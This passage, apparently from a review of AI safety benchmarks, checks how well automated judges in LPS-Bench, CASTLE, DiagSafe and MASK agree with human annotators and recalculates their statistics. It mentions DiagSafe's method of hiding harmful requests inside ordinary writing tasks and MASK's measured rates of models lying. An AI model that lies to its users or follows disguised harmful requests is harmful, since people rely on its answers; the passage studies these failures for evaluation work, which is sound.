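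The LPS-Bench annotators were internal to the project and had backgrounds in AI agents and their safety. They worked independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts or explanations. But they may have known which model they were judging, because they worked from execution logs and a sample log in the paper begins with the model's name. The paper doesn't say whether anyone removed the names first.

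CASTLE has by far the most human data. Ten experts each rated all 4,000 sampled responses on three scales, giving 120,000 scores. The paper doesn't say what they were experts in, or what qualified them to judge both Chinese and English.

Each expert received $100, or 2.5 cents per response. At one minute per response, the work would take 67 hours and pay $1.50 an hour. To earn $15 an hour, an expert would have to average six seconds per response, which is too little time to read most of the published examples. The experts may have been colleagues who worked carefully for a token payment, but a reader can't tell without knowing the time spent per response.

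Their agreement was very high, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.87 for the average safety score. Jia and colleagues don't say which ICC variant they used. If 0.87 described the average of ten raters, the reliability of one rater would be only 0.40. But readers can infer the variant because the paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, which describes single ratings. If single ratings are that reliable, an average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.98, so 0.87 is almost certainly the figure for one rater.

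CASTLE's single-rater reliability of 0.87 is far above the 0.27 of the three psychiatrists who rated chatbots' answers about mental health. Two differences could legitimately explain the gap. CASTLE describes every point on its scales, and its responses probably vary more in quality because some models saw the profile and others didn't. However, the instructions also encourage experts who are unsure to consult the "annotation lead", which would raise agreement and is hard to reconcile with the statement that they rated independently.

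The published coefficients also differ by constant amounts. CASTLE reports three measures of agreement for each of four scores, and in all twelve cases the value for Chinese is exactly 0.02 higher than the value for English. Alpha is 0.05 below the ICC in every comparison, and all twelve rank correlations between the automated judges and the experts are 0.04 higher in Chinese. Measured values are seldom this regular, even after rounding, and the paper doesn't comment on the pattern. Readers would need the individual ratings to recalculate the coefficients, so those ratings are CASTLE's most important missing disclosure.

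### Six disputed records in LPS-Bench

Chen and colleagues had the two annotators label 216 records of agents' actions as safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. The records, 72 from each of three models, covered all nine risk types. The researchers chose them without regard to the judge's verdicts, so the sample needs no correction for oversampling flagged records.

The annotators agreed on 210 of the 216 records (97.2 percent). The judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched their label on 202 of those 210, which gives the published figure of 96.19 percent. The researchers left out the other six records because they had no agreed human label to compare with the judge's.

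Leaving out disputed records can make a judge look better, because records that divide people are probably hard for the judge too. The paper gives all the counts, so readers can calculate the largest possible effect:

| Treatment of the six disputed records | Judge's matches | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 202 of 210 | 96.2% |
| All counted against the judge | 202 of 216 | 93.5% |
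| All counted for the judge | 208 of 216 | 96.3% |

The omission could have raised the reported match by at most 2.7 percentage points and could hardly have lowered it. That is less than the uncertainty from the small sample. The 95 percent interval for 202 of 210 is about 93 to 98 percent, or about 89 to 96 percent if all six are counted against the judge.

The six disputed records matter more for comparing the judge with a person, because the annotators' 97.2 percent agreement counts them and the judge's 96.2 percent leaves them out. The judge can match at most one of the two annotators on a disputed record, so its average agreement with them over all 216 records is between 93.5 and 94.9 percent. Even if it matched the same annotator on all six, its agreement with that person would be 96.3 percent. Whatever its answers on those six, the judge agrees with the annotators slightly less than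 they agree with each other.

A bigger problem is that much of the match could come from the choice of models. In the judge's published results, averaged over the nine risk types, the safe rate was about 79 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6 percent for Qwen3-8B. If the sample resembled those results and contained no technical failures, about 57 of Claude's 72 records would be safe, 11 of DeepSeek's and 4 of Qwen's. Labeling every Claude record safe and every other record unsafe, without reading any of them, would then be right for about 186 of 216 records, or 86 percent. For Qwen alone, labeling every record unsafe would be right 94 percent of the time.

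The judge did better than that, but the overall match doesn't show whether it can recognise the rare safe record from a weak model or the rare unsafe one from a strong model. The most important missing disclosure is therefore a table of counts comparing the judge's labels with the annotators' for each of the three models. The researchers must have had these counts to calculate the match. They say the public release doesn't include the audit's materials, but give no reason.

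The main comparison still holds. The judge made eight known errors, and there were six disputes. Even if all 14 concerned Claude's records and shifted its safe rate in the same direction, the rate would be off by 19 points, far less than the gap of more than 60 points between Claude and either of the other two. Smaller gaps are less certain. GPT-5.1 had an average safe rate of 68 percent across task domains and Gemini 3 Pro had 61 percent, but the annotators checked no records from either, so nobody knows whether the judge treats them alike.

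### Errors for each model and type of harm

CASTLE's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also helped write the students' questions and is the highest-scoring of the 18 tested models. Jia and colleagues chose it because its scores correlated better with the experts' than GPT-4o's did (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.72). That is a sound reason, and the sample of 4,000 responses is large enough to support it, but a high correlation over all responses doesn't rule out that the judge scores its own responses too high. The paper doesn't report how the human and automated scores compare for Claude Haiku 4.5's responses. If the 4,000 responses were spread evenly over the models, the experts rated about 220 from each, which is enough for that comparison.

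Rank correlation is also unaffected by how strict a judge is, so it can't support the claim that all models scored below 2.5. The average absolute error, which the paper reports too, is more useful. It is 0.29 for the average safety score in Chinese, so the judge could be up to 0.29 points too strict on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's corrected score could then be as high as 2.71, up from 2.42, but most other models would stay below 2.5 even with 0.29 added. The average signed difference would have shown whether the judge was too strict overall, and by how much.

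In DiagSafe, the judge using rubrics matched the human labels on 225 of 236 responses (95.34 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 92 to 97 percent). With a general instruction instead of the rubrics, the same judge matched them on 206. The 19-response improvement is too large to be chance, even under the least favourable assumption about which responses the two versions got wrong. The human labels are therefore good evidence for the paper's main claim that rubrics make this judge more accurate. However, the 95.34 percent figure comes from the best of three judges, Hy3, which also wrote the rubrics. The other two matched the human labels on 211 and 213 responses with the same rubrics.

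The human labels are less informative about the unsafe rates of individual models, because Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 236 responses were unsafe or in which direction the judge erred. The judge's unsafe rate for the sample would be almost 5 percentage points too low if all eleven of its errors were missed harms, and almost 5 points too high if all were false alarms.

An error of that size would not overturn DiagSafe's most striking result. When the researchers hid harmful requests inside ordinary writing tasks, every model's unsafe rate rose to between 1.9 and 8.4 times its previous value. Eight of the 11 models exceeded 40 percent, so their rates rose by at least 19 percentage points. If hidden requests made up the same share of the human sample as of the benchmark, just under a third, and all 11 of the judge's errors fell among them, the judge would still be wrong on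 only about 15 percent of those responses.

But DiagSafe is meant to diagnose where each model is weak, and it has 84 types of harm. If the 236 human labels were spread evenly, each type would have fewer than three. The paper most needs to disclose error rates for at least the 11 broad categories, separately for safe and unsafe responses.

MASK has a similar problem with models, because its validation sample of 150 examples, drawn from all models and scenario types, has about five for each of the 30 models. Ren and colleagues labelled by hand every step that relied on the judge and then recalculated the result. This checks the whole chain from answers to verdict, which is more demanding than checking each step separately because errors at different steps can add up. The manual and automated results agreed 86.4 percent of the time.

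If the remaining 13.6 percent were all errors in the same direction, a model's rate of lying could be off by almost 14 points. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Grok 2's rate would still be higher if the errors favoured Claude and counted against Grok, provided they were no more common for these two models than overall. But errors of that size could change the order of GPT-4o (44.5 percent), GPT-4.5 (43.5) and DeepSeek-R1 (42.9). The most useful addition to the main text's account of this check would be the direction of the errors. The account also omits how many people did the labelling and how often they agreed.

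### Answers that drop out

MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would score 100 percent. Ren and colleagues deal with this well by reporting evasions and explicitly honest answers separately. No model they show was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

The reported agreement of 86.4 percent does not match a whole number of the 150 examples, since 86.4 percent of 150 is 129.6. A few examples may have had no usable label (127 of 147 rounds to 86.4 percent), or the figure may be an average over groups.

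LPS-Bench excludes runs that failed for technical reasons from the safe rate unless the agent had already done something unsafe. Chen and colleagues explain this rule and warn that their results don't measure how reliably agents finish tasks. Because the rule excludes some harmless failures but keeps every unsafe run, an agent that often fails gets a lower safe rate than it would if those failures counted as safe. The size of the effect depends on how many runs failed, which the paper doesn't report for each model.

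DiagSafe's results also seem to leave out some responses, and this paper gives no rule for excluding them. To show that models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses, Li and colleagues compare three models with overall unsafe rates of 18.6 to 20.9 percent. The largest difference is on radiological and nuclear risks, where MiniMax-M3 has an unsafe rate of 26.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 11.6 percent. For nine of the 11 models, the rate in this category is a multiple of 2 percent, which is consistent with 50 responses each. But a rate of 11.6 percent can't come from 50 responses. With fewer than 50, only 5 out of 43 rounds to 11.6 percent.

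Seven of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 50 responses therefore appear to have no verdict. If all seven were unsafe, its unsafe rate would be 12 of 50 (24 percent), close to MiniMax-M3's 13 of 50 (26 percent). If all seven were safe, its rate would be 5 of 50 (10 percent). Even among the responses with verdicts, the difference between 13 of 50 and 5 of 43 could be due to chance.
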